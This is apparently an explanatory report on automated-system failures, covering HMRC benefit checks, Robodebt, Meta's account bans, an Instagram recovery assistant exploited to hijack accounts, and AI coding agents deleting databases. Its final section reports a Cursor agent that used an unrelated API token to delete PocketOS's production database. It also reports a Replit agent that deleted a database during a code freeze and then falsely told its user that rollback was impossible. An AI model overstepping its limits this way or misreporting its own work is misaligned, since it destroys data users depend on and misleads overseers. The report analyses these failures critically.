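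By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each, and it cited the low total as a sign that claimants' experience had not been so bad. The total is weak evidence of that, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress, and a parent who had already spent evenings collecting bank statements for HMRC might not want to start another claim. *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025) reported that Hillier had called HMRC "cavalier". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has since opened its own inquiry, *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and took written evidence until 3 July.

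### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Australia's scheme used a cruder rule, affected many more people and ran for over four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants reported those earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency, while the tax office held one annual total from each employer. Staff used to treat a mismatch between the two as a reason to investigate, and they could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to the person instead. If the person did not answer, or could not find payslips that were sometimes five or more years old, a computer divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and charged the person for any apparent overpayment.

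Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the Australian tax year, receives benefits for 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The computer now finds that she was overpaid in every one of her 13 fortnights on benefits:

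13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but another woman who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits for the same 13 fortnights and hid her wages would owe exactly A$5,850. The tax office's total is A$26,000 for both women, so better arithmetic could not have told them apart without their payslips. Averaging works for people who earn about the same every fortnight, but most people who move on and off benefits don't.

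Without staff to slow it down, the agency went from looking into about 20,000 mismatches a year to about 20,000 a week by late 2016. It passed debts to private collectors and took money from people's tax refunds.

### Why the warnings failed

The scheme began as a trial in mid-2015, went into full operation in September 2016 and ended in November 2019. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. The responsible minister was told in a briefing a few months later that legislation might have to change, but the proposal that reached Cabinet left this out.

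Newspapers found people with false debts within months of the full launch. The national ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated in 2017, and the Royal Commission found that officials had misled that investigation. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the agency neither appealed nor changed its practice. An outside law firm reached the same view in a 2018 draft, which the department never asked it to finish. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government conceded that it was unlawful.

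Most of these warnings reached officials who could ignore them with little consequence for themselves. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so accepting that the method was illegal would have left a shortfall. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. HMRC's failure was shorter partly because its critics only had to persuade the department that it had made a mistake, while Robodebt's critics had to persuade a government that the whole scheme was unlawful.

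In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million that the scheme had unlawfully collected, and that November it settled a class action for another A$112 million. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed what officials knew about the scheme, the government agreed to pay A$475 million more. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

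### Asking first and going slowly

When HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026, it put the pay-record check back at the start, added ferry and rail data, and excluded Northern Irish families who had travelled to Ireland. These changes make the match more accurate. Two other changes would have limited the harm even if the match had been no better than before.

One safeguard is to notify families before stopping their payments. HMRC now writes first and gives the family a month to reply. If they don't, it suspends payment and waits another month before deciding whether to end the claim. This means paying an extra month of benefit to people who have left the UK. For the 9,300 ineligible families in the first rollout, at one or two children each, that comes to between £1 million and £2 million, or about 2% to 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could try to recover some of it. It is hard to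 see how avoiding that cost justified stopping the payments of 14,400 eligible families.

The other is a cap on new enquiries, which HMRC set at 50 a week and raised to 100 in April. Meanwhile, a separate team checked every case and staff rang claimants to ask how they were getting on. At 50 a week, the 14 weeks of the first rollout would have reached 700 families. HMRC couldn't keep the cap this low, since 23,794 enquiries would take nine years at that rate, but a low cap allows time to find faults while few people are affected. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The final share will probably be higher, because ineligible cases took longest to close last time.

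A slow start only helps if somebody checks the results. The first rollout also began slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in its first seven weeks, but HMRC then sped up without measuring how claimants were faring. Staff could have found the problem in those 2,000 cases by telephoning 100 of the families and asking whether they still lived in Britain.

Notice also does nothing for people who don't reply. Robodebt began with a letter, and the agency took a missing reply as permission to average the person's income. In the United States, a fault in the yearly renewal of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had a similar result in 2023, again without any AI. States were supposed to check each person separately, automatically renew anyone whose records showed they still qualified, and send a form only to the others. Computer systems in about 30 states checked whole households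 at once. Children qualify at higher family incomes than adults, so a parent's failed check could block the automatic renewal of a child who clearly qualified, and if nobody returned the form, the child lost cover too. That September the federal agency in charge said that about 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their insurance back.

HMRC's new process still stops a family's benefit if they never reply, but only after two letters and two months. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is working with the Home Office to search a longer period for absences, which it had previously done by mistake. The plan includes a safeguard for parents whose time abroad came before their claim.

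## Wrongful account bans at Meta, 2025–2026

Meta closed about 152 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 96% of them automatically. Most were probably fake. Meta restored about 5.5 million accounts after appeals. Some of the people it banned ran businesses from their accounts, and Meta told some that they had broken its rules on child sexual exploitation.

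Meta's moderation system is large and heavily engineered, unlike Fox's prompt or HMRC's match, and about 40,000 people work on safety and security at the company. The small part is the link that can disable an account based on a model's score without human review.

### From a score to a ban

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, describes three kinds of tool. Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast to be human. Matching tools find copies of images, text and links that Meta has already judged to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely a new post or account is to break a rule and whether the system should act at once or pass the case to a reviewer.

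Meta tests these tools more carefully than HMRC tested its rollout. Before launch, a new tool only logs what it would have done, and reviewers check its decisions against current posts and accounts. After launch, Meta tracks how many people appeal and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, its engineers "may investigate".

Separate rules determine what happens after a flag. For most violations, Meta removes the post and may add a strike, which expires after a year, and it disables accounts that collect enough strikes. For the most serious violations, including child sexual exploitation, Meta can disable an account after one occurrence. So if a model misreads two holiday photos, one person may lose a post and the other an account, because the model flagged the second photo under a different rule. In the harm formula, the share of wrong actions is the same in both cases, but the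 harm of each wrong action is far greater in the second.

### What Meta has admitted

In June 2025 Facebook suspended a large number of Groups. *Facebook Group admins complain of mass bans* (Perez, 2025) put the number in the thousands, based on users' complaints. The suspended groups included ones for Pokémon and mechanical keyboards, and Social Media Today reported that some had hundreds of thousands of members or more. Meta blamed a "technical error" and said it had fixed it, but did not explain what the error was.

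Pinterest, the image-sharing site, also deactivated accounts by mistake that spring. It blamed an internal error and denied that AI was responsible. If that is right, an ordinary bug in a system that can close accounts in bulk can cause the kind of mass ban that users tend to blame on AI. But "internal error" and "technical error" are vague enough to include a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) with its cutoff set too low.

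Meta denies that it has a wider problem with individual accounts. More than 500 people had complained to the BBC by August 2025. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes how a former London teacher, given the name Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May after being accused of child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator then reviewed the case and upheld the ban. Instagram apologised and restored the account in late July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost access for 12 days to the Facebook groups where patients compare treatments. Meta never told the users in these stories which post had broken the rules.

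Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* quotes Meta as telling the Guardian that incorrect suspensions had not increased. They could still be common, since the error rate may already have been high.

In July 2026 the New York Times reported on five more accounts. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises two of the cases. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for fraud. A week later it rejected their appeal and told them it would permanently delete their information. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. In May 2026, other hackers had used Meta's support chatbot to seize the accounts of thousands of Instagram users. Rodney sent identity documents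 and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, without success until the newspaper stepped in.

A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts. His reply defends the new tools but does little to defend the older automated ones. The comparison with staff also doesn't show how much better the new tools are than the ones they replace.

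These stories show that wrongful bans happen and can be ruinous for the people affected, but they are poor evidence of how many there are. Reporters hear from people who feel wronged, and some of them will have broken the rules. More than 60,000 people signed a 2026 petition for human review of appeals, but the group behind it also offers account-recovery services, according to *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

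### One ban in ten

Suppose a platform has 3 billion accounts, of which 0.1%, or 3 million, break the rules. Its system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. (These are round numbers for illustration and not Meta's.)

Rightful bans: 3,000,000 × 0.9 = 2,700,000

Wrongful bans: 2,997,000,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 300,000

Precision: 2,700,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 90%

One ban in ten is an error, although 99.99% of innocent users are not banned. The same pattern appears in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which estimates that Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 posts, but that about one removal in ten was wrong.

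Precision falls as the offence gets rarer. If only 0.01% of accounts break a particular rule, the same system catches 270,000 offenders and still bans about 300,000 innocent people, so more than half of its bans are wrong. Serious offences are presumably rarer than spam, so if a system detected both equally accurately, a larger share of its bans for serious offences would be wrong. A platform can require a higher score before banning anyone for a rare offence, but it will then miss more offenders, which is also a terrible mistake when the offence is child abuse.

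Better models help less than one might expect. If the figures in the example came from the platform's staff, and Roberts's percentages applied to them directly, the new tools would ban 261,000 innocent people instead of 300,000 and catch 2.97 million offenders instead of 2.7 million. Wrongful bans would fall from 10% to 8% of all bans. To reduce that share to 1% at the original catch rate, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 110,000.

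Proving an error rate that low before launch is hard. To be 95% sure of it, a tester would have to run the system on about 330,000 accounts known to be innocent and see no false flags. Checking the bans afterwards is much easier. One person reviewing 1,000 bans at five minutes each would finish in about two weeks and find around 100 mistakes.

### When the appeal repeats the mistake

Suppose half of the 300,000 wrongly banned people appeal, along with a tenth of the 2.7 million offenders, making 420,000 appeals. If a reviewer who has not seen the first decision is right 90% of the time, 135,000 innocent people get their accounts back and 15,000 lose their appeals. The reviewer also lets 27,000 offenders back in.

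If the platform instead runs the same model over the same posts, it will get essentially the same answers. All 150,000 innocent people who appealed lose their appeals, and they make up 36% of the rejected appeals. The first decision is no less accurate than before, but far fewer wrongly banned people get their accounts back.

The platform's own statistics would make the repeated model look better than the fresh reviewer. The system appears to make no mistakes with the repeated model because no appeals succeed, compared with 39% with the fresh reviewer. The rate of successful appeals is also one of the signals Meta watches after a launch, so if the appeal process shared the model's blind spots, that signal would fail to reveal them.

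Real appeals usually fall between these two. A different model, or the same model given the user's explanation, may reach a different answer. A human reviewer isn't necessarily independent, as Ryan's case suggests. A second review adds a check only if it uses information or judgement that the first lacked.

### What Meta's own figures show

Meta's most recent accuracy figures, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company calculates precision by having people recheck a sample of the posts it acted on. The figures cover posts, not account bans, and short failures may not show up in them. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

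The EU reports do include the number of account bans appealed and reversed. The Facebook figures below come from the report already described, and the Instagram figures come from the equivalent Instagram report, Meta (2025). Both cover January to June 2025. The "other rules" rows show the totals minus the two categories that Meta lists separately.

| Reason for the ban | Accounts banned | Appeals | Restored | Appeals that succeeded |
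|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: account integrity | 37.2 million | 8.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% |
| Instagram: fraud | 171,000 | 89,000 | 45,000 | 50% |
| Instagram: other rules | 6.4 million | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 51% |
| Facebook: account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.8 million | 557,000 | 20% |
| Facebook: fraud | 320,000 | 118,000 | 43,000 | 36% |
| Facebook: other rules | 2.1 million | 844,000 | 262,000 | 31% |

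"Account integrity" is Meta's term for rules on the account itself rather than its posts. Fake accounts probably explain the huge totals, since Meta (2026) reports acting on 1.1 billion of them on Facebook worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. They also lower the average reversal rate. Meta later reversed 4.1% of all automated actions across both platforms, but on Instagram, for rules other than account integrity and fraud, the number of restored accounts was about 26% of the number banned.

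That 26% is not an error rate, because some of the restorations reversed bans from earlier months. Meta also warns that a restoration does not always mean a mistake and that it does not restore every account it banned by mistake. People who know they are guilty are also less likely to appeal. Still, in six months Instagram restored roughly one account for every 65 of its active users in the EU, who numbered about 297 million in a 2026 count. If only a tenth of those restorations corrected mistakes, Instagram's rate of wrongful bans would still be around 15 times higher than in the worked example, where the system wrongly banned one innocent account in 10,000.

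The reports show that users appealed about 86,000 removals of individual posts under Meta's child-exploitation rule across the two platforms, and Meta restored about 39,600 of the posts, or 46%. The reports do not give separate figures for account bans under that rule, so this does not show that half of those bans were wrong. It does make the BBC's stories much more believable, since one such post can get an account banned.

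About 35% of account appeals succeeded, which is evidence against the common complaint that an appeal only runs the same automated system on the same evidence. Half of all complaints from account holders and people whose posts Meta removed got an answer within 0.9 hours, which suggests a lot of automation. Appeals may work reasonably well for fake-account mistakes and badly for more serious accusations.

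Outsiders can check very little of this. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) counts more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions on several platforms. More than 5,000 were within the centre's remit, but it could judge fewer than 150 because the platforms seldom sent the post behind the ban. Meta supplied the post in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases, MyJoyOnline reported. The centre overturned 35% of the bans it reviewed. Where it could not review a ban, it was able to rule for the user by default, but its rulings do not bind the platforms. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeal process breaks the same law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

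### The Oversight Board's first case on a permanent ban

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently. Meta itself referred the Board's first case about a permanent account ban, which concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, the Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the account permanently.

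It was much less happy with the process. Meta had not promptly reviewed either threat, and acted on them only after the journalist complained twice through people she knew at the company. The same system that banned a cancer patient from his support groups had left up two credible death threats. A lower cutoff would catch more threats but wrongly ban more people. Having a competent person review threats and contested bans would reduce both kinds of mistake.

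The Board received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, and others said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board wrote that appeals "are not effective" if they put the same decision through the same automated process, especially where a single violation leads to a ban. It wants users to be able to argue their case in writing and human reviewers to handle the difficult cases first.

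The Board also noticed that Instagram has almost nothing between a warning and a permanent ban. Facebook can suspend an account for a set period, but Instagram's main intermediate penalty is to block livestreaming, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer cannot do anyway. The Board suggested temporarily making accounts read-only. With this modest change, a mistaken penalty would end by itself even if nobody read the appeal.

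Meta did not have to answer any of this. It responds publicly to the Board's formal recommendations, but the Board made none in this pilot case. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* said it was unclear whether Meta would make any substantial changes. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell praised Meta's AI support assistant for making it easier to see why Meta removed something and how to appeal. He also wants platforms to tell users when AI played a part in a penalty.

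Having a person read every appeal would be expensive. At five minutes each, the 15.7 million appeals in Meta's EU figures would occupy about 1,500 people full time. Meta has been cutting its EU moderators, from roughly 7,700 in March 2026 to 5,900 by August, according to Drecksler (2026). *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* (Skeadas, Ferentinos et al.) proposes that a person review a permanent ban before it takes effect only if the account is established and evidently run by a human. It accepts bulk bans for other accounts because a spammer can create hundreds of accounts a second with a script. An account that has been active for years is much harder to fake, and its owner has the most to lose.

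Meta permanently closed a Toronto woman's Facebook and Instagram accounts without warning. In September 2026 she was still trying to reach a person there, and she says she could plead her case only to AI chatbots (The Canadian Press, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, 2026).

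## The Instagram recovery assistant that sent password links to strangers, 2026

Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, an AI-assisted support tool sent strangers links to reset other people's Instagram passwords. Meta estimates that the strangers got into up to 20,225 accounts, none of which had two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone). Hackers posted pro-Iranian material from the old Obama White House account and the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member.

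Meta's wrongful bans locked owners out of their accounts. This tool was supposed to let locked-out owners back in, but it let strangers in by sending them password links.

### Helping people who cannot log in

People lose access to accounts when they forget a password, stop using an old email address, or get hacked, and Meta had a poor record of helping them. NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta* describes a March 2024 letter in which state attorneys general complained about account takeovers and said that users who couldn't get help from Meta were turning to their offices instead. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (December 2025), Meta conceded that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and said it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook.

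Meta released the assistant widely in March 2026, promising that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). It could reset passwords on Facebook, and Meta said it would be able to do so "in the future, on Instagram". Meta had also begun offering it to some people in the US and Canada who could not log in to either service.

Meta described the breach in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general. In it, Meta calls the tool "High Touch Support" and does not use the March product's name, though press reports treat the two as the same. Someone locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email them a password reset link.

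On an account protected only by a password, whoever opens the link controls the account. The tool had to serve people who had not logged in, so it could not use a login to tell owners from strangers. Its safety depended on where it sent the link. A stranger who asks for a link gains nothing if it goes to an address already on the account.

### The missing check

According to Meta's letter, the system did not properly verify that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. This check is a simple comparison of two addresses. When they didn't match, the system should have rejected the request, but it sent the password link to the address the person gave.

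A simple alarm based on a daily count of links sent to unfamiliar addresses could have exposed the fault on the first day, because the correct number, by Meta's own description, was zero. Meta discovered the fault after 44 days, on 31 May, the same day that word of it began to spread on the messaging service Telegram, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In March Meta had described an AI system that stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Hackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts in this breach, but Meta had presented that system as an early test, so it may not have been monitoring these accounts.

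Both the start and the end of the 44-day period are uncertain. Meta dated the breach to 17 April in its filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General, listed under *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites messages in which hackers said the flaw was several months old. Both accounts could be right if the flaw existed before the first theft that Meta can identify.

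Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the attack. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access on 2 June, and that people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Meta's fix may have locked out some of those users, because it required every potentially affected account to pass a security check before anyone could use it. Hackers advertising stolen usernames for sale also had a reason to claim the method still worked.

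### 20,225 or 34,000

Meta counted an account as potentially affected if someone had reset its password through the tool, it had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in the state an "upper bound" because some of the logins may have been by the owners. An owner who had lost access to an old email address and typed in a new one could have received a link through the same fault, and Meta's logs would show much the same activity as for a thief. SecurityWeek applies the same reasoning to the total of 20,225.

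The higher number comes from internal documents that the New York Times obtained. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report that the breach affected about 34,000 accounts and that hackers got into 20,000 of them. They don't explain what happened to the other 14,000. Most likely, someone reset the passwords but could not log in, often because of two-factor authentication. The headline of Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) is therefore misleading, although the article gives both numbers.

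It is also unclear from the Maine listing whether 20,225 is a worldwide total. Maine and Nebraska, which have about 3.4 million residents combined, had 30 and 37 of the affected users. At that rate the whole United States would have about 6,700, a third of the total. Either Meta counted users in other countries, or the hackers concentrated on places with more celebrities and large companies than Maine and Nebraska.

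Some hackers wanted usernames to sell, and according to Krebs on Security they claimed to have taken short ones with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. For most victims, the worst loss was probably privacy. Intruders could potentially read direct messages and reach linked accounts, and Meta says it does not know what, if anything, they looked at. Returning an account to its owner does not make messages private again if someone has read them. The harm to individuals could be very serious, though the breach as a whole was far from a national catastrophe.

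### The confused deputy

Security engineers have called this kind of fault a "confused deputy" since 1988, when Hardy described a Tymshare compiler that overwrote the company's billing file. A confused deputy is a program that has powers its users lack and mistakenly uses them on a user's behalf. The compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, and no way to determine which applied to a given file name. Hardy's remedy was to have the user supply permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write to that file only if the user could.

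The Instagram fault fits the definition well. Meta's system could send a reset link for another person's account to an address chosen by a stranger, which the stranger could not do alone. The stranger supplied an account name and an email address, and the system used its own power to connect the two.

Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here because a locked-out person has no permission to hand over. The closest equivalent is to have the person name only the account, and have the system send the link to the address on file. Programmers then can't forget to compare a supplied address with the one on file, because the request doesn't include an address. This design fails owners who can no longer use the old address, who are among the people most in need of help. They would have to prove their identity another way, and Meta already had an optional selfie video, which its December announcement mentions.

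By Meta's account, the deputy was the code that could issue a link and should have checked the address. The chatbot took the request, and that code acted on it. Most of the news coverage put the chatbot in the deputy's role instead. For instance, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot.

### The model or the code around it

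Meta says the AI was not at fault. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," it wrote to the attorneys general, blaming a bug in "a separate code path". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told the New York Times that some internal checks had failed but that the AI agent had not caused this.

If Meta had replaced the model with a plain web form in front of the same code, with one box for the username and one for the address, strangers would still have received the links. A much better model would probably not have helped either, unless it could see the address on file and refused to continue. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff. That is a real problem in general, but persuasion matters only when a rule is enforced, and this system did not enforce its rule.

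Meta is probably right about where the bug was, but nobody outside the company has seen the code. Meta also has an interest in blaming a single faulty check, which is easier to fix than a product that should not exist.

Critics focus instead on the assistant's authority. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, wrote that companies should not build support bots that let someone take over an account with one request. Paganini, in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, argues that an assistant that can change who controls an account becomes part of the security perimeter, the barrier attackers must get through. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, blames the practice of handing support over to AI.

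Meta's explanation doesn't address Willison's or Paganini's criticisms. If the tool worked as intended, then Meta meant to let an unidentified person reset a password through a chat, with only one check on where the link was sent. When that check failed, accounts were protected only if their users had set up two-factor authentication.

Some evidence also suggests that the fault lay in the integration between the chatbot and the reset system. Meta says it will repair the check in "the Instagram recovery entry point", and according to internal documents it paused one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and left its other products on. If Instagram's ordinary password reset had the same hole, Meta would presumably have had to fix that too. The model and the ordinary reset may both have been sound, and the new route between them may have lacked a check that the old route had. This would resemble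 Tymshare, where the compiler's code was correct until the operators gave it a new licence. But Meta has not explained what its "separate code path" was, or whether it was new.

The 404 Media criticism about replacing people is weaker but has some merit. A support worker with the account open on a screen might notice that the address was different, even without being told to look. Fraudsters do fool support workers, but a worker may become suspicious after a few odd requests, and the hackers got into about 460 accounts a day on average. When a company automates a job like this, somebody has to write down the checks that staff did out of common sense.

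### What Meta promised and what it will change

In its March announcement, Meta said that people would keep a key role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Its examples did not include deciding whether a person asking for a password reset owns the account, though a mistake there can also cause someone to lose their account.

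In its letter, Meta commits to a narrower repair. Before it relaunches the tool, Meta will make the system check email addresses against the account's existing information, and it is reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. It does not promise to involve a person, limit the number of resets, or wait before a reset takes effect, so apart from the email check, the tool will have the same power as before.

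Meta can reasonably say that quick help benefits locked-out owners. Isaac and Tan report its claim that AI agents raised the number of people in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year. But Meta had already announced a 30% improvement in December, when it was still testing the assistant only on Facebook, and credited it to a redesigned recovery process that included better recognition of familiar devices. The figure is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot needs the power to reset Instagram passwords.

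A one-day wait would preserve most of the benefit. Whenever a reset involved a new email address, Meta could first send a warning to the old address and the phone number on file, then give the owner a day to cancel. An owner who had been locked out for weeks would lose one more day, but an owner who saw the warning could stop a theft.

Two-factor authentication worked because the faulty code had no control over it. Tangermann reported that the hackers had got past it, but Meta's letter contradicts this, and the hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it. People often get locked out because they lose a phone, so Meta will be under pressure to let the assistant help with that too. If the assistant could switch off the second factor for someone who had not logged in, one missing check would again be enough for a stranger to take over an account.

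Law firms announced in June that they were looking into class actions, but there is no public sign so far of a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty over the breach. An older case about hacked Facebook accounts, *Isgur v. Meta*, is still going. Filed in September 2024, it alleges that hackers took hundreds of thousands of accounts and that Meta gave the owners no way to get them back, according to *Meta Platforms Sued Over 'Repeated Failure' to Protect Facebook Accounts*. In what appears to be the same case, a federal judge dismissed the claims in January 2026 because the users had not identified a promise that Meta broke, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). He let them try again, and by July he had indicated that the new version would probably go forward, according to *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*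 (Yuan, 2026).

Meta has not publicly announced a relaunch of the Instagram tool. After the breach, Meta was still advertising the assistant on its *Customer support* page, with password resets available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram".

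## The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, along with the backups stored with it. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data on Sunday.

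Unlike the Instagram thefts, this incident involved no attacker, and nobody asked the system to delete anything. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool in which a language model edits files and runs commands. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship.

### One call on a Friday afternoon

Most of this account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X the next day by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage where a Railway customer keeps its data. To do that it needed an API token, or key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it in a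 single command to delete the volume, which Railway's system carried out. The volume held the production database, the one that real customers use. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, describes the same command and borrowed token, so the two companies agree on how the deletion happened.

Some press reports date the incident differently. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on 25 April. Crane published his post that day, but he calls 23 April "the day before our incident", and the AI Incident Database also gives 24 April. The often repeated 30 hours is how long Crane had been waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote the post. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old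 backup, but the newer data stayed missing for about two days.

The data from those three months included every recent reservation and new customer. Crane spent Saturday helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed. A permanent loss could well have ruined PocketOS, and perhaps a few of the firms that depended on it, though the incident came nowhere near causing harm on a national scale.

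### Getting the data back

Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway kept them in the same volume, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but it took two days to reach somebody who could restore the data. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

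Other customers seem to have had less luck. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, reported on Railway's support forum having deleted the wrong production volume with the same call, and did not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Some weeks after the PocketOS case, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, cited Railway's blog post and asked for a similar recovery, having heard that Railway could do nothing. There may be technical reasons for the difference, but Crane's post had 6.8 million views by the end of April, and other customers cannot plan around a recovery that depends on reaching the chief executive.

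The forum thread from 13 April also shows that Railway had warning that an ordinary user could destroy a company's data by making an ordinary mistake with the call, and that Railway did not change the call.

### What the "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and its reply got more attention than any other part of the story. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

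The agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model given a disaster and a list of rules will write an explanation that fits both, whether or not that reasoning influenced the earlier command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, written by a company that sells software for controlling agents, also raises the question of whether the reply came from the original session or from a new one interpreting what had happened.

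The reply also gets the rules slightly wrong. The one it quotes bans destructive "git commands" (git is the standard tool for tracking versions of code), and deleting a Railway volume is not one. PocketOS may also have had a broader rule, since ServiceNow describes one. Still, Crane's claim that the agent broke every rule rests partly on the agent's loose reading of them. The guess about staging is believable because of the task the agent was on, and would be just as believable without the reply.

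A similar accident in July 2025 gives a better reason to doubt what an agent says after it causes damage. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application on Replit, where users create software by chatting with an AI agent. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning no changes at all, but the agent deleted his production database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, it then wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated its own performance 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. Nobody can check whether it panicked, but it also told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not roll the database back. Vanlightly's *Remediation* reports that he tried the rollback and recovered his data.

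SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent therefore had no basis for its answer, and a user who trusted that answer would have lost the data permanently.

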